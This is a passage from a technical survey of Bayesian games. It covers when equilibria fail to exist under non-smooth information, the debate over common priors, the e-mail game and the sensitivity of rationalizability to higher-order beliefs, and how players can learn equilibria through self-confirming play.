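The proof also works for approximate equilibria in which no type can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. The next type's probability of choosing U is at least 0.2 away from at least one of 0.3 and 0.7. So of two types that differ only in their first sign, at least one must be "decided", meaning that it chooses its better action with probability at least 0.95. Any type that precedes a decided type must choose its own better action with probability at least 0.96. The three steps of the proof then hold with "undecided" in place of "randomising".

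The published article, *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014), simplifies the set of states by replacing the numbered stages with two alternating labels. It also uses this game to build another that has no equilibrium even in non-measurable strategies.

### Smooth information

Hellman and Levy show which patterns of information make this failure possible. They call the common-knowledge relation smooth if a measurable function ψ can give every component its own label, so that

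ψ(ω) = ψ(ω′) exactly when the states ω and ω′ are in the same component.

When the components are countable, this is equivalent to having a measurable set that contains exactly one state from each component.

Their theorem covers games with finitely many actions, bounded payoffs and purely atomic types. A type is purely atomic if it spreads all its probability over a finite or countable list of states, as every type in Hellman's game does. The theorem has two directions:

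- If the relation is smooth, the game has a measurable equilibrium whatever its payoffs are.
- For every non-smooth relation that the information of finitely many players can generate, there are beliefs and payoffs for which the game has no measurable equilibrium, or even an epsilon-equilibrium for small enough epsilon. These beliefs can come from a common prior.

To prove the first direction, Hellman and Levy use smoothness to number the states in every component in a measurable way. Each component then becomes a game with states 1, 2, 3 and so on. All such games have equilibria, and a selection theorem lets them choose one for each game measurably. To prove the second direction, they embed Hellman's two-player game in the given relation and set all other payoffs to zero.

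The second direction still allows some games with non-smooth information to have an equilibrium. In the contribution game, for example, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 always contributes and player 2 never does. Neither strategy depends on the player's type, so this remains an equilibrium whatever information the players have about costs.

Milgrom and Weber's theorem requires a density that cannot exist when there are uncountably many types and beliefs are purely atomic, so the two existence results cover different games.

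Suppose a player can't tell apart real numbers that differ by an integer. This relation is smooth, because each component contains exactly one number from 0 up to but not including 1. It remains smooth if a second player learns only the number's absolute value. But Hellman and Levy show that smoothness can fail if a third player sees an amount without knowing whether it is a total or one person's share in a group of unknown size. Smoothness also fails if the players see a data record that is endless in both directions and don't know which entry is the middle one.

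The relation is smooth if every component is finite, or if the states within each component are at least some minimum distance apart. These two tests are enough for many models.

Non-smooth information can also make players bet against each other despite a common prior. In an example that Hellman and Levy adapt from Lehrer and Samet, each component is a chain of states that extends infinitely in both directions. Player 1 can't tell ω₀ from ω₁ or ω₂ from ω₃, and player 2 can't tell ω₁ from ω₂ or ω₃ from ω₄, and so on along the chain. Each player assigns equal probability to the two states they can't tell apart. The game as a whole has a common prior, but a single component can't have one, because it would have to give infinitely many states the same probability.

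Suppose player 2 pays player 1 nothing at ω₀ and 1/2 at ω₁, receives 3/4 at ω₂, and pays 7/8 at ω₃, with the pattern continuing in both directions. Player 1 expects to gain 1/4 when unable to tell ω₀ from ω₁, and player 2 expects to gain 1/8 when unable to tell ω₁ from ω₂. Both players expect to gain at every state of the component, although one player's winnings are always the other's losses. No measurable bet on the whole state space can do this, and Hellman and Levy prove that with a common prior and smooth information, such bets are also impossible on almost every component.

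### Approximate equilibrium ex ante

The ex ante and interim conditions agree for exact equilibrium but not for approximate equilibrium, as Hellman's game shows. Let every type that is active at stage 10 or later choose U, and let all earlier types best-reply along the chain. The action of a type at stage 1 then depends on only nine signs, so the strategies are measurable. No type before stage 10 can gain by deviating, but from stage 10 on, every type whose first sign is minus can gain 0.3. These stages are so rare that neither player can gain more than 0.0006 on average. A later cutoff makes the average gain arbitrarily small, but types after the cutoff whose first sign is minus can still gain 0.3.

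Simon and Tomkowicz compare such a rare set of types to a firewall, because allowing mistakes there removes the whole measurability problem. In *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*, Hellman and Levy (2021) prove that a firewall exists in a large class of games, those with purely atomic types and a hyperfinite common-knowledge relation, meaning it is the limit of a growing sequence of relations with finite components. Every game in this class, including Hellman's, has an ex ante epsilon-equilibrium for every epsilon above zero.

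Simon and Tomkowicz constructed a three-player game where no firewall works. Each state is an infinite binary tree with a random zero or one at every node. Removing the root leaves two subtrees, which are also states, so every state leads to two others instead of one. The main player's best action on a tree depends on the digit at its root and on that player's own actions on both subtrees. Each of the other two players relays the main player's action on one subtree. Roughly speaking, a firewall can interrupt a chain with one rare cut, but interrupting every branch of a tree takes too many cuts for them to stay rare.

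The proof is by contradiction. If the players use measurable strategies and none of them can gain more than 0.001 ex ante, the main player must follow a parity rule, similar to the product of signs in Hellman's game, on at least 99.6 percent of trees. However many digits one fixes, the rarer action then has an average share of at least 1/3 among the trees with those digits. But under a measurable strategy, this share would have to shrink to zero as one fixes more digits.

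Payoffs in this game go up to 2,000, so an epsilon of 0.001 is one two-millionth of the largest payoff. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the looser approximations that would satisfy most applied modellers. Simon and Tomkowicz believe two players would be enough for such an example, but leave the question open.

### Adding every possible belief

An analyst who isn't sure what the players might believe may want to use Mertens and Zamir's universal type space, which contains all coherent belief hierarchies. But using this space can turn a game that has an equilibrium into one that has none.

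In *The Context of the Game*, Friedenberg and Meier (2008) compare the types that the players consider possible with a larger set that an analyst uses. In their example, Ann knows whether a coin toss came out high or low, while Bob considers both equally likely. The analyst adds a second type of Bob with a different belief, although Ann is certain that this type doesn't occur.

An equilibrium of the analyst's game always gives an equilibrium of the players' game if one ignores the extra types. But an equilibrium of the players' game may not extend to the analyst's game, because the extra types must also play best replies and may have no equilibrium among themselves. Even if the analyst's game has an equilibrium, some equilibria of the players' game may not extend to it, because some of the extra types may consider the players' own types possible.

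The first of these problems occurs in the universal type space. If both players in a game with the two payoff tables from Hellman's example are certain that the first sign is plus, both choosing U is an equilibrium. But the universal type space also includes types whose beliefs form Hellman's endless chain, and these types can't all play best replies in a measurable way. It also includes types whose beliefs range over the whole chain. Like the extra player who bets on everyone's average behaviour, these types have no expected payoff if the strategies in the chain aren't measurable. Friedenberg and Meier adjust Hellman's payoffs slightly so that the opponent's action always matters, and the resulting game has no equilibrium on the universal type space.

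Friedenberg and Meier take a type space to represent the context of a game, including the experiences that led the players to rule out certain beliefs. An analyst should therefore include only the beliefs that the players' situation allows, and not add others as a precaution.

### How often this matters

Hellman and Levy regard non-smooth models as "rare and unusual cases, requiring a conscious effort to conjure up". They expect most applications with a continuum of states, such as models of profits or elapsed time, to have an equilibrium. Hellman had earlier called the counterexamples a sharp warning to modellers, who routinely assume that an equilibrium exists because one always does in finite games.

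The first view seems right for hidden costs and valuations, although this is an intuition, not based on a count of published models. In Hellman's game, a player's exact type limits the other player to at most three possible types, those types in turn limit the first player's, and so on without end. A firm's exact cost rarely limits a rival's cost to three possible values. If each player observes the other's situation with some continuous noise, the types usually have a density and the problem disappears.

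Hellman notes that the example still has no equilibrium after small changes to the payoffs and to the types' beliefs, so a modeller whose players do have such information can't restore one by adjusting a parameter slightly.

Nonexistence matters most when a modeller replaces a large finite game, which has an equilibrium, with a continuous one that is easier to solve but may not have one. Approximating a continuous game with a finite one can also mislead. Suppose a modeller cuts Hellman's chain off at stage 100 by making every type from that stage on choose U, then repeats the calculation with a cutoff at stage 101. In each solution, exactly half of the types at stage 1 choose U, so the average looks stable, but half of the types at that stage switch actions between the two solutions. To detect the problem, the modeller has to compare what individual types do as the approximation becomes finer.

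## When the prior is not shared or not commonly known

An existence theorem shows that some profile of strategies satisfies the equilibrium condition, but not that the players know enough to play it. In the contribution game at p = 0.5, player 1 needs to know how likely player 2 is to have a low cost and what player 2 would do at each cost. Player 1 can't work out player 2's strategy from that probability alone, because the game has five equilibria at this p. A high-cost player 1 contributes in one and stays out in another.

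*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* gives sufficient conditions for two players' conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. A player's conjecture is a probability distribution over the other's actions. The conditions are that both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture. In a Bayesian game, each conjecture must also cover every type of the other player.

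The interim definition of equilibrium doesn't need a common prior, and neither do the existence results of Kojevnikov and Song. Most applied models assume one, though, and usually also assume that every player knows it.

### The argument over common priors

Harsanyi assumed a common prior partly for a practical reason, since a single distribution generates all the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. He extended the theory to players whose beliefs fit no common prior, but also considered how an apparent conflict between beliefs can be spurious. For example, player 2 might expect player 1 to have a low cost because player 2 has seen a first-aid badge on player 1's car. Once the analyst includes this observation in player 2's type, the beliefs may fit a common prior.

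Robert Aumann defended the common prior assumption on the principle that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*). Aumann (1976) had already shown in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

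To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that player 1 gives the event probability r and player 2 gives it probability s. Take the smallest set of states that is common knowledge. Player 1's information divides this set into groups, and the event has probability r within each group, so it has probability r in the whole set. By the same reasoning, player 2's groups imply that the event has probability s in the whole set. Under a single prior the event has only one probability in the set, so r = s.

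Two drivers can violate this. Suppose player 1 thinks that the costs are independent and that each is low with probability 0.5. Player 2 thinks that a storm has made the costs correlated and, whatever their own cost, believes with probability 0.8 that player 1's is the same. If both know all this, they openly assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to the event that their costs are equal, so their beliefs have no common prior. They would also bet on the event. Player 2 would pay 0.65 for a ticket worth 1 if the costs match, and player 1 would sell it at that price.

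Liang (2018), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians*, cites evidence that people publicly disagree, for example about inflation, company earnings and how quickly borrowers will repay their mortgages. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

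Other critics doubt that a common prior means anything when there was no ex ante stage. Dekel and Gul point out in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that constructing types from belief hierarchies produces each type's beliefs but no prior. In their example, two players know some fact, but neither knows whether the other knows it. To describe this, the analyst adds three states to the real one, two in which only one player knows the fact and one in which the fact is false. Applying Aumann's principle means considering what player 1 would believe with player 2's information. But that information includes not knowing whether player 1 knows the fact, and player 1 can't be uncertain about that.

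Faruk Gul makes the same point in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted 2023). He argues that the prior stage is meaningless if the states only represent belief hierarchies, and that the theory is no longer Bayesian if the prior is meant literally.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, reply that a common prior can be read as a statement about the players' present beliefs. On this reading, two players have a common prior if they don't openly disagree about any aspect of their beliefs, including the expected value of any bet. They illustrate this with an example of Gul's. Player 1 knows whether it is raining. Player 2 gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5, and player 1 considers both equally likely, rain or no rain. No event shows an open disagreement, but the following ticket does:

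| | Player 2 gives rain 0.4 | Player 2 gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Player 1 averages across a row and always values the ticket at 0.11. Player 2 averages down a column, using the probability at the top, and always values it at 0.12. Both know this, so they could trade at 0.115 with each expecting to gain. Assuming a common prior therefore means ruling out such trades, which doesn't require imagining an ex ante stage. Bonanno and Nehring are less sure that their reading works for more than two players. They also find that Aumann's argument for equilibrium needs a stronger condition, under which the players' beliefs contain no errors and the players commonly believe this.

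The reply makes the assumption meaningful but gives no reason to believe it. When preferences are hidden, the best reason is that the players are drawn from a real population. Dekel and Gul accept a common prior in a private-value auction if the bidders come from a population whose distribution of preferences is common knowledge. They see no plausible justification of this kind for private values with correlated beliefs, although a storm whose frequency both drivers know seems to provide one.

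Even when players share a prior, they have to know what it is. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* notes that the usual arguments support only the claim that rational people update from the same prior, not the claim that they know that prior.

### The contribution game with different beliefs

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 has a low cost with probability 0.5, while player 2 thinks that player 1 has a low cost with probability 0.8. Neither player's belief depends on their own cost, and both players know both numbers. These different beliefs fit a common prior in which the costs are independent and player 1 is more likely to have a low cost.

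When both probabilities were 0.5, it was an equilibrium for low-cost types to contribute and high-cost types to stay out. Player 1 would still be content with this, but player 2 now expects player 1 to contribute with probability 0.8:

| Type | Chance that the other contributes | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from staying out | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, low cost | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes |
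| Player 1, high cost | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Player 2, low cost | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | No |
| Player 2, high cost | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |

A low-cost player 2 gains 0.1 by staying out, so the profile is no longer an equilibrium.

The two one-sided equilibria, in which one player always contributes and the other never does, survive because they don't depend on how likely a low cost is.

The remaining equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Player 1 contributes with probability 0.25 when her cost is low and never when it is high. Player 2 always contributes when his cost is low and contributes with probability 0.4 when it is high. Player 2 therefore expects a contribution with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and player 1 expects one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. These probabilities make low-cost player 1 and high-cost player 2 indifferent between contributing and not contributing. Player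 1 contributes much less often than player 2, even though she probably has the low cost.

The example of the drivers who disagree about the storm gives a similar result without a common prior. If only low-cost types contribute, a low-cost player 2 again expects a contribution with probability 0.8 and so prefers not to contribute. The one-sided equilibria still exist.

So far each player has known the other's beliefs. Now suppose player 1 wrongly thinks that both probabilities are 0.5 and that this is common knowledge, and plays the symmetric equilibrium of that game. Player 2 knows this and believes player 1 has a low cost with probability 0.8, so player 2 never contributes. A high-cost player 1 doesn't contribute either, expecting player 2 to do so half the time, and gets 0 instead of the 0.2 from contributing. This can happen even if player 1's belief about player 2's cost is accurate,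 because player 1 is mistaken about what player 2 believes about player 1.

### The e-mail game

Mistakes about beliefs can matter however many layers deep they lie. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed this with two players who want to coordinate, only one of whom learns which game they are playing. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, give a version with these payoffs, player 1's first:

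| | Player 2 attacks | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 attacks | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Player 1 does not | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players commonly know that θ = 0.4, both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is neither attacking. A player wants to attack if the other attacks with probability above 0.6.

Now let θ be −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability. Only player 1 sees θ. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and then chooses an action.

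After ten messages, both players know that θ is 0.4, both know that both know it, and so on for several more rounds. Yet neither attacks:

1. If player 1 sees that θ is −0.4, attacking loses at least 0.4, so player 1 doesn't attack.
2. If player 2 has received nothing, either θ is −0.4, which had prior probability 1/2, or it is 0.4 and the first message got lost, which had probability 1/4. The first case is therefore twice as likely, and player 1 doesn't attack in it. Attacking would bring player 2 at most 2/3 × (−1.4) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.8.
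3. If player 1 has sent one message and received no answer, either the message got lost (probability 1/2) or it arrived and the answer got lost (1/4). With probability 2/3, then, player 2 has received nothing and won't attack. Attacking would bring player 1 at most 2/3 × (−0.6) + 1/3 × 0.4, or about −0.27.
4. Every later type is in the same position as in step 3. It thinks with probability 2/3 that its last message got lost, in which case the other player is of a type that won't attack.

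Weinstein and Yildiz then replace −0.4 with 1.2, a value at which attacking is best whatever the other player does. The same argument now shows that everyone attacks. A player 2 who has received no messages gets at least 2/3 × 1.2 + 1/3 × (−0.6) = 0.6 from attacking, and every player who knows that θ is 0.4 gets at least 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × (−0.6), or about 0.07. After many messages, the players' beliefs in the two versions differ only at a very high order, but their actions are opposite.

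More reliable messages don't help in the first version. If each gets lost with probability ε, a player who is waiting for an answer believes that the last message got lost with probability

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* derives. This is always above 1/2, so the other player attacks with probability below 1/2, and attacking requires 0.6. The second version is more delicate. There 1/(2 − ε) must itself exceed 0.6 for the argument to work, so more than a third of messages must get lost.

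*Faulty Communication* finds that the result survives more realistic message timing and more than two players. But the result depends on how the players communicate. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate on the riskier but better action if messages rarely fail, even with very few layers of knowledge. A modeller should therefore consider who might have missed which message, as well as how many layers of knowledge the players have.

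### Small doubts can select any rationalizable action

An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are not a best reply to any belief about the remaining actions. In the contribution game at p = 0.5, both actions are rationalizable for every type, because each type contributes in one of the one-sided equilibria and stays out in the other.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the e-mail game's sensitivity to higher-order beliefs is typical. For any type in a finite model, any action that is rationalizable for it, and any number k, there is another type, in another finite model, whose first k orders of belief are almost the same as the original type's and for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The theorem uses a richness assumption, which is that for every action, the possible payoffs include some at which that action is strictly best whatever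 the others do.

The contribution game shows how this works if costs outside the usual range are conceivable. Suppose both players actually have a cost of 0.3, and build a chain of types:

1. A player with a cost of 1.2 stays out, because contributing would bring −0.2.
2. A player with a cost of 0.3 who is certain of facing the first type contributes.
3. A player with a cost of 0.3 who is certain of facing the second type stays out.
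4. A player with a cost of 0.3 who is certain of facing the third type contributes, and so on.

The eleventh type has the same beliefs as a player in a game where both low costs are common knowledge, except at the tenth order and above, and it stays out. If the chain instead starts from a player with a cost of −0.1, who would enjoy helping and so contributes whatever the other player does, every action is reversed and the eleventh type contributes. An analyst who knew the first nine orders of a player's beliefs exactly could not tell which chain the player was in.

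Weinstein and Yildiz build similar chains in the general proof. They start with a belief under which the desired action is the unique best reply, then replace each opponent's action in that belief with a type of that opponent for whom the action is the only rationalizable one. Requiring a common prior doesn't prevent this. They use Barton Lipman's result that a common prior places no restriction on beliefs up to any finite order, apart from a condition on which states have positive probability.

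Economists often choose among equilibria by adding a criterion, such as picking the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The theorem implies that no such criterion yields additional predictions that survive small changes in beliefs, because a prediction survives those changes only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy.

The changes in belief needn't be as contrived as an endless exchange of e-mails. Weinstein and Yildiz describe a model by Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which each player privately observes θ with a small error and both also see a public signal y. As the errors shrink, the private observations become far more precise than the public signal. Still, players attack only if their own observation is above a cutoff x that solves

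x = Φ(√π · (x − y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For x = 0.4, this gives y of about 0.54. Players who observe θ = 0.4 almost exactly will therefore attack if the public signal is above 0.54 and hold back if it is below. The public signal tells them little about θ, but a lot about what the other player will do.

The main criticism of the theorem concerns its richness assumption. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that the assumption drops all common knowledge about payoffs, which makes the test needlessly demanding in many settings. If it is common knowledge that costs lie between 0.3 and 0.8, neither chain in the contribution game has a first type. But richness is not always necessary. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that a similar result holds for repeated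 games even when the altered types believe that the repeated-game payoff structure and the discount factor are common knowledge.

Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge another limit of their theorem, which treats types as close if their beliefs are similar, however unlikely the model that contains them. If there is a real ex ante stage, an analyst can take that likelihood into account. Suppose the analyst gives probability 0.8 to θ = 0.4 being common knowledge and 0.1 to each of the two e-mail games. Exchanges long enough to produce ten orders of mutual knowledge are so rare in the e-mail games that an analyst who observes ten orders should be over 99.9 percent sure that θ is common knowledge. Interactions among drivers from a known population have a real ex ante stage, but a one-off crisis between two governments probably does not.

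### When the choice of type space matters

Even an analyst who knew every order of the players' beliefs would have to choose a type space, because two type spaces with the same belief hierarchies can have different equilibria.

Suppose that in the contribution game at p = 0.5, both drivers see whether the last digit of a roadside number is odd or even, and the two are equally likely. They learn nothing about costs or about anyone's beliefs about costs, so their hierarchies are the same as before. But a type can now include the digit, which allows a new equilibrium. Player 1 contributes only if the digit is odd, and player 2 contributes only if it is even. The victim always gets help, and each driver's ex ante payoff is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725. No equilibrium of the original game gives these payoffs.

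A modeller who leaves out the digit is therefore assuming that the players can't use it. Weinstein and Yildiz cite a result by Adam Brandenburger and Dekel that, in a game of complete information, adding types that differ only in ways that don't affect payoffs can turn any distribution over rationalizable strategies into an equilibrium. With a common prior, the only distributions this can produce are correlated equilibria, in which players respond to related signals as the drivers do here.

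Interim correlated rationalizability, which Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Morris proposed in a 2007 paper, avoids the problem. It works in rounds:

1. Start with all actions for every type.
2. Keep an action for a type only if it is a best reply to some belief about the unknown facts, the others' types and the others' actions. This belief must agree with what the type already believes about facts and types, and give probability one to actions that survived the previous round.
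3. Repeat, and keep the actions that survive every round.

The word "correlated" refers to step 2, which lets a player suspect that the others' actions are related to the unknown facts in ways that their types don't explain. The surviving actions depend only on a type's belief hierarchy, so a roadside number doesn't change them. Which actions survive the first k rounds depends only on the first k orders of belief.

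The concept also doesn't require players to predict each other's strategies correctly, but its predictions are often weak. In the contribution game at p = 0.5, it eliminates nothing.

If the high cost is 1.2 instead of 0.8, iterated elimination leaves only one profile. The first round eliminates contributing for high-cost types. A low-cost player then expects a contribution with probability at most 0.5, which is below 0.7, so the second round eliminates staying out for low-cost types.

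### Testing a prediction

Before relying on an equilibrium, a modeller can vary what the players believe and see whether it survives:

1. **Give each player their own belief.** Find the range of beliefs for which every type's action stays best. In the symmetric equilibrium at p = 0.5, each type must give the other player a low cost with probability between 0.2 and 0.7.
2. **Let players be unsure of each other's beliefs.** If everyone's belief is in that range, the profile remains an equilibrium whatever the players believe about one another's exact numbers. If someone might be outside it, add that type and solve the game again.
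3. **Look for types with a dominant action.** If a player could have such a type, or could suspect that another player suspects it, add the type and eliminate actions round by round. If nobody could, write down the payoff limits that everyone must commonly know.
4. **Find the rationalizable actions.** If more than one remains for some type, the prediction depends on the players expecting the same equilibrium, and the modeller should say whether a convention, a conversation or past play creates that expectation.

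Three predictions for the contribution game at p = 0.5 give different results:

| Prediction | Beliefs about a low cost that preserve it | Only rationalizable profile? | Smallest loss from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only low-cost types contribute | 0.2 to 0.7 | No | 0.2 |
| Player 1 always contributes, player 2 never does | Any | No | 0.2 |
| Only low-cost types contribute, when the high cost is 1.2 | Below 0.7 | Yes | 0.2 |

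Errors about costs do not affect the second prediction, but the players' beliefs about costs do not determine which driver should call. The third prediction does not require the players to agree on who calls, and it also holds under small changes in higher-order beliefs.

The last column measures how much error in expected payoffs each prediction can tolerate. Liang uses a margin of this kind for players who see the same data but interpret it differently, such as investors who forecast demand by fitting curves of different complexity. If their methods all converge uniformly to the same answer, a strict equilibrium of the limiting game becomes very likely to hold as data accumulate. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone gets a lower expected payoff. The players need more data if the margin is small or the forecasting problem is complicated. If the methods can fit curves of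 unlimited complexity, no amount of data is enough, because some curve always fits the past perfectly and still predicts that demand will collapse.

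## Whether players can learn the equilibrium while preferences stay hidden

Players who lack a prior may still have experience. A driver who has passed many accidents knows how often someone else stopped to call, and a regular bidder knows how high bids usually go. In *Learning to play Bayesian games*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) ask when such experience leads to Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

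In this model, players repeat the same game, and chance draws new types each round from a fixed distribution P. The players know their own payoffs and everyone's possible actions, but not P or one another's strategies. They need not know anything about one another's preferences. After each round, player i sees a signal yᵢ(a, t), which depends on everyone's actions a and types t. It may reveal everything that happened, only the player's own payoff, or nothing. Players learn from these signals alone and don't try to deduce what a rational opponent would do. They also don't try to influence later rounds, which is reasonable if they meet a new opponent each time.

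### Self-confirming equilibrium

Learning can stop once every player sees only what they expected to see. A strategy profile s is a self-confirming equilibrium if each player i has a belief P̂ᵢ about the distribution of types and a conjecture ŝ₋ᵢ about the others' strategies that meet three conditions:

1. Player i knows how often each of their own types occurs, so P̂ᵢ(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ).
2. Every action that type tᵢ uses is a best reply to the belief and the conjecture, meaning that it maximises

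   Σ P̂ᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · ŝ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)

3. When type tᵢ uses such an action, player i expects each signal exactly as often as it occurs:

   Σ P̂ᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · ŝ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) = Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · s₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ)

   where both sums run over the combinations of others' types and actions that produce the signal.

Here t₋ᵢ can also include facts that no player observes. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the conjecture must be correct, so ŝ₋ᵢ = s₋ᵢ. In a self-confirming equilibrium, both the belief and the conjecture can be wrong, as long as the errors don't show up in the signals that the player's own actions produce. Every Bayesian Nash equilibrium with the correct prior is therefore self-confirming, but the reverse may not hold.

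Dekel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single player who chooses In or Out. Out always pays 0. The payoff from In depends on whether the player is Brave or Timid that round, and on a state, L or R, that the player doesn't see:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 1 | 2 |
| Timid | 2 | −1 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and the player sees their own payoff. When Brave, the player always goes In and learns from the payoffs that L and R are equally common. If the player understands that the state is independent of their type, they can calculate that In is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 when they are Timid, so they go In then too.

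But the player might believe that the state is always R when they are Timid. They then stay Out in those rounds, get 0 as expected, and never see evidence against the belief. Any belief that R has probability above 2/3 in those rounds has the same effect. Staying Out when Timid is therefore self-confirming, although it isn't optimal under the correct prior.

### Seeing what the others do

If players see everyone's types and actions after each round, they learn both the prior and the strategies, and the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Bayesian Nash equilibria with the correct prior. The same is true if players see only their own payoffs, as long as every combination of actions and types gives a different payoff, because each player can then infer everyone's types and actions from the payoff.

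Dekel and colleagues prove a third result that fits hidden preferences better than the previous two cases. If values are private and all players move at the same time, seeing the others' actions is enough to learn the equilibrium. A player's payoff then depends on the others' types only through the others' actions, so a player who knows how often each combination of those actions occurs can find a best reply without knowing which types chose them or why.

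When p = 0.5, the contribution game has an equilibrium in which only low-cost types contribute, so each player sees the other contribute in half of the rounds. This rate is between the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7, so neither type wants to change its action. Player 1 may wrongly believe that player 2 has a low cost in 80 percent of rounds and contributes in five-eighths of those. This error doesn't change player 1's choices, because the belief also implies a contribution rate of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The players can follow the equilibrium forever without learning each other's costs, or even how common each cost is.

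When types are correlated, players must keep a separate record of how others play for each of their own types. In the storm example, if only low-cost types contribute, a driver sees the other contribute in half of all rounds but in 80 percent of the rounds in which the driver's own cost is low. A driver who pools all the rounds will keep contributing when their cost is low, although staying out would give a higher payoff.

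Learning takes longer when the observed frequency is closer to a threshold. At p = 0.5, the standard error after 25 rounds is 0.1, so the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2 are two and three standard errors away. At p = 0.69, the frequency is 0.01 below the upper threshold, and a player needs about 8,600 rounds to reduce the standard error to 0.005. The other player may also change strategy in the meantime. Dekel and colleagues don't model this process. They show where play can settle, but not whether it will settle or at which of the game's five equilibria.

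### What players can miss

Suppose the drivers in the contribution game see only their own payoffs. A driver who doesn't call for help can tell from a payoff of 1 or 0 whether the other called. A driver who calls gets 1 − c either way and learns nothing about the other. It is therefore self-confirming for both to call at either cost, each believing that the other never does. Each gets 0.45 on average, and neither discovers that their own call was unnecessary. At p = 0.5, this is the only self-confirming outcome besides the five equilibria if the drivers understand that their costs are independent, because any driver who sometimes doesn't call learns how often the other does.

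Seeing actions is also not enough when values are interdependent. In an example by Dekel and colleagues, player 1's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, and both players choose +1 or −1. Player 1's payoff is their type times their action, so they always match their action to their type. Player 2's payoff is player 1's type times both players' actions. Because player 1's type times their action is always 1, player 2's payoff equals player 2's own action, so player 2 should choose +1.

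Now suppose player 2 sees player 1's actions but not player 1's type or the payoff player 2 receives. Player 1 chooses +1 in two-thirds of the rounds. Player 2 might wrongly conjecture that player 1 always chooses +1 as type −1 and tosses a coin as type +1. This fits the observed actions, because 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Under this conjecture, player 1's type times their action averages −1/3, so player 2 chooses −1, expecting an average payoff of 1/3 but getting −1 every round. This mistake can persist even if player 2 knows exactly how common each type is.

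The possible outcomes are:

| What players see after each round | Where learning can settle |
|---|---|
| Everyone's types and actions | Only at an equilibrium with the correct prior |
| Own payoff, different for every combination of types and actions | Only at an equilibrium with the correct prior |
| Others' actions, with private values | Only at the strategies of such an equilibrium, though beliefs about types may be wrong |
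| Others' actions but not own payoff, with interdependent values | Possibly elsewhere |
| Own payoff, the same for some combinations | Possibly elsewhere |
| Nothing | At any strategies that aren't dominated ex ante |

The results assume that players trust their own estimates. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who worry that all their models of the others may be wrong. More informative feedback still reduces the set of self-confirming outcomes, but an equilibrium in which players randomise may no longer be self-confirming. For example, in the symmetric equilibrium of the contribution game at p = 0.8, a low-cost player is indifferent only if the other contributes exactly 70 percent of the time. A player who fears that this figure is slightly too high will always contribute, so the equilibrium no longer holds. Formenti recovers the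 usual equilibria for players who see their payoffs and worry only about errors that are consistent with their observations.

### Learning and different priors

Dekel and colleagues doubt that players could learn to play an equilibrium in which they hold different priors but predict one another's strategies correctly. Signals informative enough to reveal the others' strategies will usually also reveal how common each type is, and then the players no longer disagree.

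In their example, player 3 is a left type or a right type with equal probability and always goes in the matching direction. Players 1 and 2 can each take a safe 0.75 or make a bet. Player 1's bet pays 1 if player 3 goes left, and player 2's pays 1 if player 3 goes right. If player 1 thinks 90 percent of types are left and player 2 thinks 90 percent are right, both bet in equilibrium. Once they see player 3 go each way half the time, they know a bet is worth only 0.5, and both take the safe payoff. No common prior would make both bet, since left and right would each need a probability of at least 0.75.

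With two players and private values, any strategies that different priors produce could also be supported by some common prior. Each player's belief about their own type doesn't affect their choice, so an analyst can form a common prior by combining player 1's belief about player 2 with player 2's belief about player 1. But this common prior may be wrong. In the earlier example where player 2 thought that player 1 had a low cost with probability 0.8, one equilibrium had player 1 contribute a quarter of the time when their cost was low and never when it was high. If the true probability is 0.5, player 2 will see a contribution in 12.5 percent of rounds instead of the expected 20 percent. A high-cost player 2 will then always contribute, so the original strategies will no longer be an equilibrium.

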